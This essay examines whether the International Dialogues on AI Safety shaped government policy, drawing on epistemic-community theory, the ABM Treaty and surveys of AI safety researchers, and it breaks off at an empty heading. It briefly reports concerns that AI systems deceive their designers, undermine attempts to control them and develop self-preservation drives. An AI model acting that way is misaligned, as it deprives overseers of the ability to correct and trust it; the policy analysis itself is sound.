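# Epistemic communities and the problem of shared causes in claims that AI safety dialogues influenced policy

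## What does it mean to say that a scientists' dialogue influenced AI policy?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where senior scientists and governance specialists, most of them from China and Western countries, discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and sign a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings, five of which have taken place since October 2023. Over the same period, governments have issued summit declarations, laws, frameworks and security warnings about AI. Some of these contain ideas that had appeared in the scientists' statements a few months earlier, and some participants credit the dialogues with shaping official policy.

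The latest meeting shows why influence is hard to judge. In April 2026 the group met in London and warned that non-state actors with little technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In June the cybersecurity authorities of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five Western countries, warned that AI was lowering the barrier for malicious hackers and put the timeline at months, not years, according to IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat*.

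The scientists may have influenced the agencies, or both groups may have been reacting to the same event. That spring the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at breaking into software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that the US government had access to Mythos, and that Britain's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation in April. So at least two of the five governments could see the danger for themselves. The scientists had probably seen it in Mythos too. The English text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) mentions flaws in "every major operating system and browser", which is close to the description of Mythos that Chatham House quotes.

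### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Examples include two meetings in Geneva, the US–China meeting on AI in 2024 and the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The EU's delegate called the UN event the first meeting dedicated to AI governance for all UN members (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

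Track II dialogue is unofficial. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, defines it as meetings where academics, former officials or civil society leaders explore what their governments may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts.

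The tracks are less distinct than their numbering suggests, because "unofficial" describes the capacity in which people speak and is a poor guide to how close they are to government. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) point out that Track II participants can keep close professional ties to government so long as they speak for themselves. They also expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones. Some IDAIS signatories hold public posts. For example, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the 2024 Venice statement.

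Influence is also one of Track II's purposes. Guest and colleagues adopt a definition from work on conflict resolution that lists "developing strategies, influencing public opinion" among the goals of Track II. People who run such meetings therefore have good reason to look for influence and to report it when they think they see it.

### How IDAIS works and what it has asked for

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International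 Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), lists "inform intergovernmental processes" among the meeting's purposes. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop the meeting, then co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The Forum was a sponsored project of FAR.AI until it became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

The participants soon settled into a routine of agreeing a text among themselves and then taking it to politically influential people. In Beijing they agreed their statement on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice the audience was a group of policy experts that included former heads of state, and in Shanghai it was again senior Chinese officials and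 technology executives. These accounts all come from the organisers, who name no serving official and record no promise. They are decent evidence that some Chinese officials knew of the Beijing statement by 11 March 2024, but they don't show what those officials would have done without it.

The demands themselves have shifted from meeting to meeting.

At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, the signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their request that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

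**Beijing, March 2024.** This meeting produced the best-known text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five prohibitions:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to increase its own power unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
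- None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

To enforce these, the signatories wanted states to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether its rules met a global standard. They repeated the one-third spending figure.

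The Venice dialogue in September 2024 was about enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks for three things: agreements between national safety authorities on preparing for emergencies, a framework that requires developers to prove a powerful model safe before deploying it, and independent research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim. It also praises two intergovernmental summits and the AI safety institutes that followed from them, and asks states to fund those institutes properly. On that point the scientists were responding to what governments had already done.

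In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories focused on deception, specifically evidence that AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists their three requests: mandatory safety evaluation and monitoring, verifiable global red lines with an international body to coordinate on them, and research into systems that are safe by design.

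The Safe AI Forum hosted the fifth meeting with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London in April 2026. The meeting covered cyberattacks and biological misuse. The participants asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

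### Two published claims

Zhang makes the boldest claim of influence. FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), quotes him as describing the results and statements of IDAIS as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in formulating their policies and regulations.

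Zhang gave no example of a law, a clause or a ministry. Since the Venice statement was only days old, he can only have meant the two earlier ones, the older of which had been public for less than a year. His claim calls for caution because he is a founder of the series and was speaking in its publicity, but he is also a well-connected Chinese scientist who may know things about Chinese policymaking that outsiders don't. I would trust him less about "many governments". Even taken at face value, the claim is fairly modest, because an official can consult a document and cite it in a briefing without changing the rule he had planned to write.

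The ITU claim looks more independent. ITU's report says that consensus statements from Track II initiatives, such as those from Ditchley and Beijing, "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations", but it does not identify the negotiations. The organisers had also used the verb "inform" in 2023 to describe what they hoped to do.

A single footnote supports the sentence, citing *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They compared 44 government and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, to find subjects the two countries might usefully discuss. They deliberately left out international declarations, so their method could not have traced a dialogue statement into a negotiation. In their background section, they write that Track II diplomacy "further advanced" official cooperation and then describe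 the Ditchley and Beijing statements, but they give no case of a negotiator using either.

The sources are also less independent than the UN's name suggests. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Robert Trager and his team at Oxford wrote the white paper that contains the ITU sentence, according to the foreword by ITU's secretary-general, and Trager signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. This does not make the claim false, since people inside a process often know most about it, but Zhang and the ITU report are not two separate sources.

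The evidence of influence is firmer for the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where scientists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA. Guest and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from the meeting's summary statement. IDAIS has no similar paper trail, but that is weaker evidence against its influence than it seems. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, and they favoured confidentiality partly because a good proposal can become controversial once people know its source. A dialogue that followed their advice and succeeded might leave very little on the record.

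### Four things "influence" can mean

Zhang and the ITU report could be right in one sense of "influenced" and wrong in another. In every sense, the test is whether the official text or its timing would have been different if the dialogue had not taken place. The senses differ in what they assume the world would have been like without the dialogue.

In the most ambitious sense of influence, the dialogue originated the idea, which would otherwise be missing from the official text unless somebody else had thought of it. IDAIS has a weak case here, for reasons its organisers might well accept. Guest and colleagues, one of whom was Heide, advised organisers to put existing proposals in front of participants, including licences for the largest training runs and safety evaluations before deployment. When the Beijing signatories asked for registration above a threshold of computing power, the United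 States already had a similar requirement. Siddiqui and colleagues record that President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. News reports can also make an idea look newer than it is. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* presents the Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, sixteen months after the Beijing signatories had demanded human approval for any self-copying or self-improving system.

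A dialogue can matter a great deal without originating an idea if it brings one from another country to officials who would otherwise have met it later, in a garbled form, or never. For that to be plausible, the other channels must have been poor. Those between the United States and China were at least open. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent referred to American model evaluations in a white paper. But a reference in a company white paper is very different from Geoffrey Hinton or Andrew Yao explaining the matter to a senior official in person, and IDAIS arranged meetings of that kind in both Beijing and Shanghai.

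Officials may also know an idea but avoid it because it sounds like science fiction or looks like a concession to a rival. A dialogue can make such an idea *respectable*. Guest and colleagues hoped that a public statement would show each country that experts in the other were worried too, so that neither held back from safety measures in the belief that the other would not reciprocate. Here the signatures matter more than the content, and a statement with nothing new in it could still be effective. Without the dialogue, the officials would have known the idea but left it out. This seems the most promising sense of influence for IDAIS, given who signs its statements, but it is hard to prove because the official text would read the same whichever eminent people had reassured its drafters.

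Finally, a dialogue can change when governments adopt a policy they would have adopted anyway. Closeness in time is weak evidence for this, because organisers plan around official calendars. IDAIS dates its first statement to 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Britain had announced the summit in June, and IDAIS describes the Ditchley meeting as coming "ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit". Scheduling alone would have produced this sequence, even if no delegate had read the statement. A claim about timing needs some evidence that officials moved a decision forward or back.

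### Common cause and convergence

A *common cause* is a factor that produces both the dialogue statement and the official text, so that they match even if neither affected the other. Mythos is a possible common cause in the London case, and the existing proposals on licensing and evaluation are possible common causes in the Beijing case. A group of people can also be a common cause. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. Members of such a network might both advise a ministry and attend a dialogue. If a common cause explains the whole match, the official text would have been the same without the dialogue.

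*Convergence* is a looser concept, in which an idea spreads among experts and officials by many routes, none of them necessary. The dialogue may have been one of those routes, and may have reached someone with influence, but the policy would have been much the same without it.

China offers a possible example. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI, in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. A year earlier, IDAIS participants had taken their statement on that danger to senior Chinese officials. But others were raising it too. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, an account of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, records a warning about loss of control from Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April. Xi also may not have meant the same thing as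 the scientists. DigiChina's *Forum* includes a caution that the party may be leaning towards a broader notion of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power. If so, there is less similarity between the speech and the IDAIS statement to explain.

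## What is an epistemic community, and how is it said to change policy?

The theory of epistemic communities is an account of how networks of experts come to influence governments. According to Mai'a Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013), the sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term in 1968, and international relations scholars adopted it in the 1970s. Most now use a definition from a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

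There Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, describes a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. They may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

- principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field and what various policies would do about them;
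- notions of validity, which are their own standards for weighing and testing knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, which is a set of practices aimed at particular problems, presumably in the belief that people will be better off as a result.

A profession is not an epistemic community, because its members share methods and ways of explaining things but not aims. Economists are a profession, but the Keynesians among them could be an epistemic community. Members of interest groups and social movements share aims but have no common account of causes.

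Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermine their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In a study of whaling from the same journal issue, M. J. Peterson separates the whale scientists from both the industry's managers and the environmentalists who lobbied against them. Haas's test is strict and hard to apply, because a sincere expert and a well-informed lobbyist may look much the same until the evidence turns against them.

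Epistemic communities are usually small and don't need to hold formal meetings. A community can start in one country and become international through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. Haas adds that when people in different countries work together on a common policy agenda, with no material interest binding them, a transnational community probably exists already. By that reasoning, if AI safety experts form such a community, a joint statement from a dialogue is partly a sign of it, and the community's ideas may have been reaching governments by other routes before the dialogue took place.

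### From uncertainty to office

The process begins when officials do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. They may be unable to estimate a policy's consequences, or its success may depend on what other states choose. They need someone to explain how the problem works and what is likely to follow from each option. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions will not help them much. Haas's examples are avoiding nuclear war and responding to a suspected threat to the ozone layer.

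Officials do not always realise how little they understand, and they often ask for help only after a crisis. Sometimes the experts' own findings have the same effect, when they reach the news and put pressure on politicians.

Besides answering the question, the experts explain causes and effects, connect the problem to others, and work out who would gain or lose from a decision. This can change what officials believe is in their country's interest. Cross recounts a case studied by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, the extension of world trade rules to services such as banking. At first, governments did not talk about services as trade and thought opening them to competition was risky. A community of services experts persuaded them otherwise, and governments brought services into the negotiations.

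Once officials accept the experts' description of how a problem works, the experts can use it to rule out some options by arguing that they would fail. Officials still make the decision, but they have fewer options to choose from.

Finally, the experts take posts at regulators, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where they draft background reports and brief diplomats. Haas calls this institutionalisation, and it lets a community's views outlast the crisis that created the demand for them. Cooperation may even continue after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

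This last step makes experts powerful, but it also makes their influence hard to attribute to any particular event. If members of a community help to write an official text, it will resemble their other writings whether or not some of them also met at a dialogue and signed a statement.

### What a researcher would have to show

The methods for demonstrating influence are "straightforward but painstaking", in Haas's words. A researcher has to:

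1. identify the members of the community;
2. establish their principled and causal beliefs, from early publications, testimony, speeches and interviews;
3. trace what they did and show their influence on decision makers at various points in time;
4. identify credible alternative outcomes that their influence foreclosed;
5. explore other explanations for what the decision makers did.

He recommends using counterfactuals, or asking what would have happened without the community. He also wants to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare policy before, during and after the community's activity.

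Membership, beliefs and activities are easy to document because delegation lists show the same names recurring and experts publish their opinions. A foreclosed alternative is much harder to document because it is a policy that nobody adopted, and testing a rival explanation means studying people other than the experts. Researchers are therefore most likely to skip these two steps, but without them a study shows only that some experts wanted a policy and later got it. The claims that Ya-Qin Zhang and the ITU report make for IDAIS have this gap.

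### The arms controllers and the ABM Treaty

The best historical comparison for AI dialogues is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. It allowed each side two defended sites, and a later protocol cut this to one.

American strategists reasoned that a defence against missiles could be dangerous even though it threatens nobody directly. In their view, each superpower held back from attacking because the other could retaliate. If one side built a defence, the other would add missiles to overwhelm it, and both would end up poorer and no safer. Worse, a country that thought it could stop a weakened retaliation might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

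Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in turning this reasoning into an international practice. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders depended on theories and models to predict what one would be like and to work out how to prevent it. Experts developed the theories in the United States. The American government selected them as its basis for negotiation, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty finally embodied them.

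Cross notes two complications in this account. Policymakers treated the experts' theory as proven, although nobody could test their scenarios. The American government had also initially selected the community, which makes the direction of influence less clear, because a government partly decides its policy when it chooses its advisers.

Adler attributes the change in policy mainly to the community and its theory, and treats the meetings between American and Soviet experts as a way of passing ideas to the Soviet side. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet archives and interviews for his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), looks at the same events from the Soviet side and gives the meetings more credit. He focuses on the Soviet scientists who attended a small Soviet–American study group on disarmament and the larger Pugwash conferences, which had brought together researchers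 from both blocs since 1957.

Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the American case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, but did not convince their Soviet colleagues. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. A year later the Soviet government announced that it was ready to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive systems, and formal talks opened in November 1969.

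Evangelista credits Soviet scientists who had learned the argument abroad and had the standing to press it at home. He also thinks the Soviet system shaped their chances, because few people could reach the leadership, but leaders who changed their minds did not have to win over a legislature.

The two accounts are more compatible than they look, because Adler explains where the idea came from and Evangelista explains how Soviet leaders came to consider it. They differ over what would have been lost without Pugwash. If Adler is right about the community, American negotiators would have brought the same theory to the formal talks, and McNamara had already presented it to the top of the Soviet government. But without Pugwash, trusted Soviet scientists might not have made the argument to their own leaders. The easiest claim to defend is therefore the modest one that Pugwash made Moscow readier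 to seek strict limits, though some treaty might well have followed anyway.

The Soviet change of position can also be explained without the scientists' influence. In September 1967, after Kosygin's refusal but before that change, the United States announced that it would build its own missile defence. Even a Soviet leader who had never heard of Pugwash could have seen the appeal of restricting a competition that his country might lose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's creators and supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side at the same time. People who wanted advantage could therefore support the treaty without accepting the arms controllers' theory of stability.

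Adler has a reasonable answer. He concludes, as quoted in *Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), that the theory explains why the superpowers thought of cooperation in terms of arms control "in the first place". Self-interest can explain why two rivals would want to cap an expensive race, but it explains less well why they put such tight limits on weapons that shoot down other weapons. Those limits look strange without the theory, and they are the part of the treaty where the case for the experts' influence seems strongest.

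Archives can show that officials encountered an idea more easily than they can show how it affected them. A dated delegate's report that repeated an American argument and had a senior official's note in the margin would show that the argument had reached that official through the meetings. Drafts of negotiating instructions that changed soon afterwards and cited the report would be stronger evidence. Even then, a historian would have to judge whether the leadership would have reached the same position a few months later because of cost or the American programme. A lack of such documents would prove as little as it does for IDAIS, and the records of top-level Soviet decisions on strategic weapons are only partly open.

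### Cohesion, and the case of space debris

Adler describes his arms controllers as an aggregation of several factions, united mainly against common rivals. His description doesn't establish how much agreement a community needs. Cross proposes that the more cohesive a community is, the more influence it is likely to have. She treats strength as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they share a culture. A community that is weak on one of these measures can still be an epistemic community.

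Her example of cohesion comes from the European Union's military committee. When governments give their senior officers firm instructions that contradict the group's consensus, the officers often stay away and send their deputies to read the instructions out.

Cross's version of the theory gives meetings a bigger role than Haas's, in which a conference mostly spreads ideas. Cross thinks a meeting can also strengthen the community itself, because time together, especially in small informal groups, builds ties and habits of reaching agreement. A dialogue might then affect policy years later through people who came to trust each other there, even if no official ever read its statement. Such an effect would be very hard to trace. Members of a cohesive community also tend to make the same case wherever they speak, which helps them persuade people but makes it difficult to tell which occasion mattered.

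Cross also broadens the theory to include communities of generals, diplomats, clergy and people who work inside government. She regards uncertainty as a normal condition of international politics, so experts may be influential without a crisis. Each of these changes is sensible, but together they let the theory fit so many cases that it is difficult to test. She does set some limits. For example, a gathering of "Free Tibet" activists probably would not qualify, because they are motivated by a moral cause rather than professional expertise. The link between cohesion and influence remains a hypothesis, and Adler's arms controllers are an awkward case for it because they were quarrelsome but very influential.

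Miloslav Machoň (2023), in *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations*, applied both versions to space debris. Dead satellites and discarded rocket parts in low orbit move at up to eight kilometres a second and can destroy a working spacecraft. The United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space discusses the problem and decides by consensus. Machoň asked whether the organisations advising the committee behaved as epistemic communities, judging them by their common culture, how they selected and trained members, and the quality and frequency of their meetings.

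He then sets four conditions for his hypothesis. The organisations had to qualify as epistemic communities, uncertainty about debris had to create a demand for their help, their representatives had to get the subject onto the agenda, and the eventual decision had to match what they wanted. He concludes that experts from three non-governmental bodies, concerned with astronautics, space research and space law, helped put debris on the committee's agenda. He also finds that the committee was influenced by experts in a governmental body, the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, when it adopted guidelines on preventing new debris.

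The finding about the agenda is plausible, since the records of the negotiations and the studies that experts presented can show who raised the subject. The finding about the guidelines is weaker, because all four conditions can be met without establishing what the committee would otherwise have done or ruling out other reasons for its decision. Countries with expensive satellites had an obvious reason to want less debris. The coordinating body was itself governmental, so the same record could also fit a case in which governments settled the matter among their technical staff and then approved it at the UN. Officials can belong to an epistemic community too, as Cross would reply, but then a match between advice and decision is not enough to show that experts changed a government's mind.

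### Objections to the theory

Critics of the theory worry about how scholars choose their cases. Cross complains that most of the research consists of single case studies, and she mentions that Anthony Zito admitted choosing an easy test in his study of European policy on acid rain. Experts propose far more policies than governments adopt. Anyone who starts from an adopted policy and works backwards will nearly always find some experts who recommended it, but will learn little about those whose advice was not adopted.

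Defenders can point out that the theory has a remedy for biased selection. Haas asked for comparisons with places where no community was active, and his special issue included a case that showed the limits of expert influence. In that case, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped to plan the postwar monetary order and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from "the political whirl". Cross also thinks her measures of cohesion could help to explain failures. But applying this remedy takes much more work than writing a success story.

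A more cynical objection is that leaders seek experts' advice to legitimate a policy they already want, leave the experts to work out the details, and blame them if it goes wrong. Haas accepts that this sometimes happens. The official text will then match the experts' views because officials chose experts who agreed with them. Haas replies that a community brought in for political reasons may still impose its own views and move policy towards goals its patrons never intended. That is possible, but it has to be shown in each case, preferably with evidence of what the leader believed before the experts arrived.

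The experts may also have mixed motives. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross answers, asks whether they are pursuing their careers or reflecting their own countries' strategic interests. Haas reports that in the ozone negotiations, atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their scientific beliefs although these ran against their company's immediate economic needs. This is some evidence that experts can hold to their beliefs against such interests, but one episode does not show that experts generally do, or what motivates those whose beliefs and interests coincide.

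The strongest objection concerns power. David Toke and Krebs argue that scholars take experts' access to decision makers for granted. Krebs accepts that experts might dominate a technical question, such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of international politics from them. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop add that experts need political allies and end up bargaining like everyone else to win them. On that view, a treaty may result more from its supporters' deals than from their knowledge.

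Cross answers the point about access by saying that many communities sit inside government, where they can reach decision makers directly. That is true, but officials can still ignore advisers who work near them. Haas concedes that although transnational experts influence the form of specific policies, how far states follow their preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power. He also acknowledges that states have often reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, and cites studies of how the United States, Britain and Canada regulated pesticides.

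Given that concession, a powerful state's decision to act on a danger may have little to do with experts, because rivalry, cost or public alarm could be enough to prompt it. Experts are more likely to have affected how the state defined the problem and what it chose to restrict.

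## Do AI safety experts form an epistemic community?

A core group of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI fits Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community fairly well. AI experts as a whole don't, and neither does the broad group of people trying to make AI less harmful. The answer therefore depends on who counts as an AI safety expert, and scholars who have applied the theory to AI have included different groups.

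In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) defines the community broadly to include researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, mainly around company and university labs in the United States and Europe.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues (2024) identified a much smaller group. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they think overlapping communities have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future), and the study of threats to humanity's survival. Ahmed's team looked at four ways the group recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These reinforce each other. For example, a student might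 meet the arguments on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, and continue to read the forum after joining a lab or policy organisation.

Ahmed's team used the term "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas. They looked for shared values and ways of producing knowledge, while Haas also requires recognised expertise and a common policy aim. They mostly left out parallel groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so their work is better evidence that this community exists than that it is the only one.

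*Epistemic communities* gives a formal definition that helps explain why the boundary moves. The definition starts with a list of the concepts that a few people have in common. Their community is the largest set of people who share all of those concepts. Adding a concept to the list can shrink the community but never enlarge it. Nearly everyone in the field belongs if the list contains only "AI can do harm", but most AI researchers drop out if it also contains the technical vocabulary of AI safety.

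### Values and beliefs about causes

Wanting to prevent harm is too common a value to distinguish a community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that counting all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety fits poorly with how safety researchers talk about their own field. The values that Ahmed's team describe are more distinctive, because they prioritize preventing human extinction over most other problems. But forums and career advice attract the most committed people, and many who work on safety may not share these values. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes a fluid group with no formal membership, held together by shared concerns.

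The best figures on causal beliefs come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025), a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Most of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows the average ratings for five of these statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

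| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

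The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and others saw it as an agent that might resist control. These views differ on what causes the danger, so AI experts are not one epistemic community by Haas's standard. The safety researchers look like a distinct community within the larger profession.

That second finding is shakier than the first. Most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, and ten people from one programme could be expected to agree. The response rate was also low, and people with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to answer. The survey predates the AI systems of the past two years, which may have changed some minds.

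Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63% of respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Causation could also run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage on AI risk, their views barely changed.

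### How members judge knowledge

Haas asks only that members share standards for weighing evidence. The standards don't have to be good ones.

AI safety researchers have some habits of their own. Many of the systems they worry about do not exist yet, so they rely on forecasts and thought experiments more than engineers usually do, much as Adler's nuclear strategists relied on theory. Many also publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes quick, detailed discussion there that academic venues rarely offer. Machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers before peer review, but safety researchers differ in that most of the readers who check their forum posts already belong to the community.

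Outside checks on AI safety research seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' aims compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations in some detail. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The results suggest that researchers share a habit of admitting limits but have no shared rule about verification. Navaie also proposes a code of eight principles, which suggests that the field has not yet settled its standards.

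### A common policy aim

In 2020 the aims were varied. Belfield covers campaigns between 2013 and 2019 for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, for ethical and safety principles, and against particular company projects. He then applies five conditions that Mai'a Cross gives for an epistemic community to be persuasive:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
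- The field has respected data, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions.
- The experts act early, or while the decision is still a technical one.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

He judged that all five broadly held, but he expected the issue to become less novel and more political, and left open whether the community would stay united.

Belfield's paper is more useful for explaining why the AI community was well placed to have influence than for proving that it was an epistemic community. He says that its members share causal beliefs and tests of validity, but he does not measure either. Some of the successes he cites may have had little to do with expert authority. In 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Belfield explains in a second analysis that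 such workers were scarce and expensive to replace, so their employers had reason to listen even if they learned nothing from them.

The smaller group concerned with catastrophic risk now has a clearer aim. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. They agree on where to work but may still disagree about what to ask for. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), a workshop report by behavioural researchers, gives a more specific account. It describes a community that offers governments structured evaluations and practical steps such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and fits these into existing regulation. The report counts the new AI safety institutes and the recurring summits among the community's successes.

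Researchers from another field see the safety community as distinct and organised, which is some evidence that it is. Their claim about its influence is harder to assess, because governments were also reacting to ChatGPT and might have wanted institutes of some kind anyway.

### The division between safety and ethics

Belfield listed OpenAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI alongside the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute as new groups. Since then, the differences between AI safety and AI ethics researchers have become more obvious. Ethics researchers concentrate on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, and some think talk of extinction draws money and attention away from those harms. Some engineers complain that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system.

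In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division between the two fields. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the fields also depended on a few people, as the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

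The same data give a reason for doubt, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. This probably exaggerates how many people work in both, since one stray keyword was enough to count, but it suggests that the subjects overlap more than the collaborations do. The study also leaves out forum posts, preprints and company reports, where the community that Ahmed's team describes does much of its work. It therefore shows a social division among academics but can't show how cohesive the safety core is.

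The word "safety" can conceal the division between the two communities. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls it a boundary object, a concept that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. In the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, safety meant preventing harms such as bias in ordinary use, while in SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, it meant mainly preventing mass casualties and huge financial damage. The ideas in an official text that calls for "AI safety" may therefore have come from either community or both.

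### Chinese and Western experts

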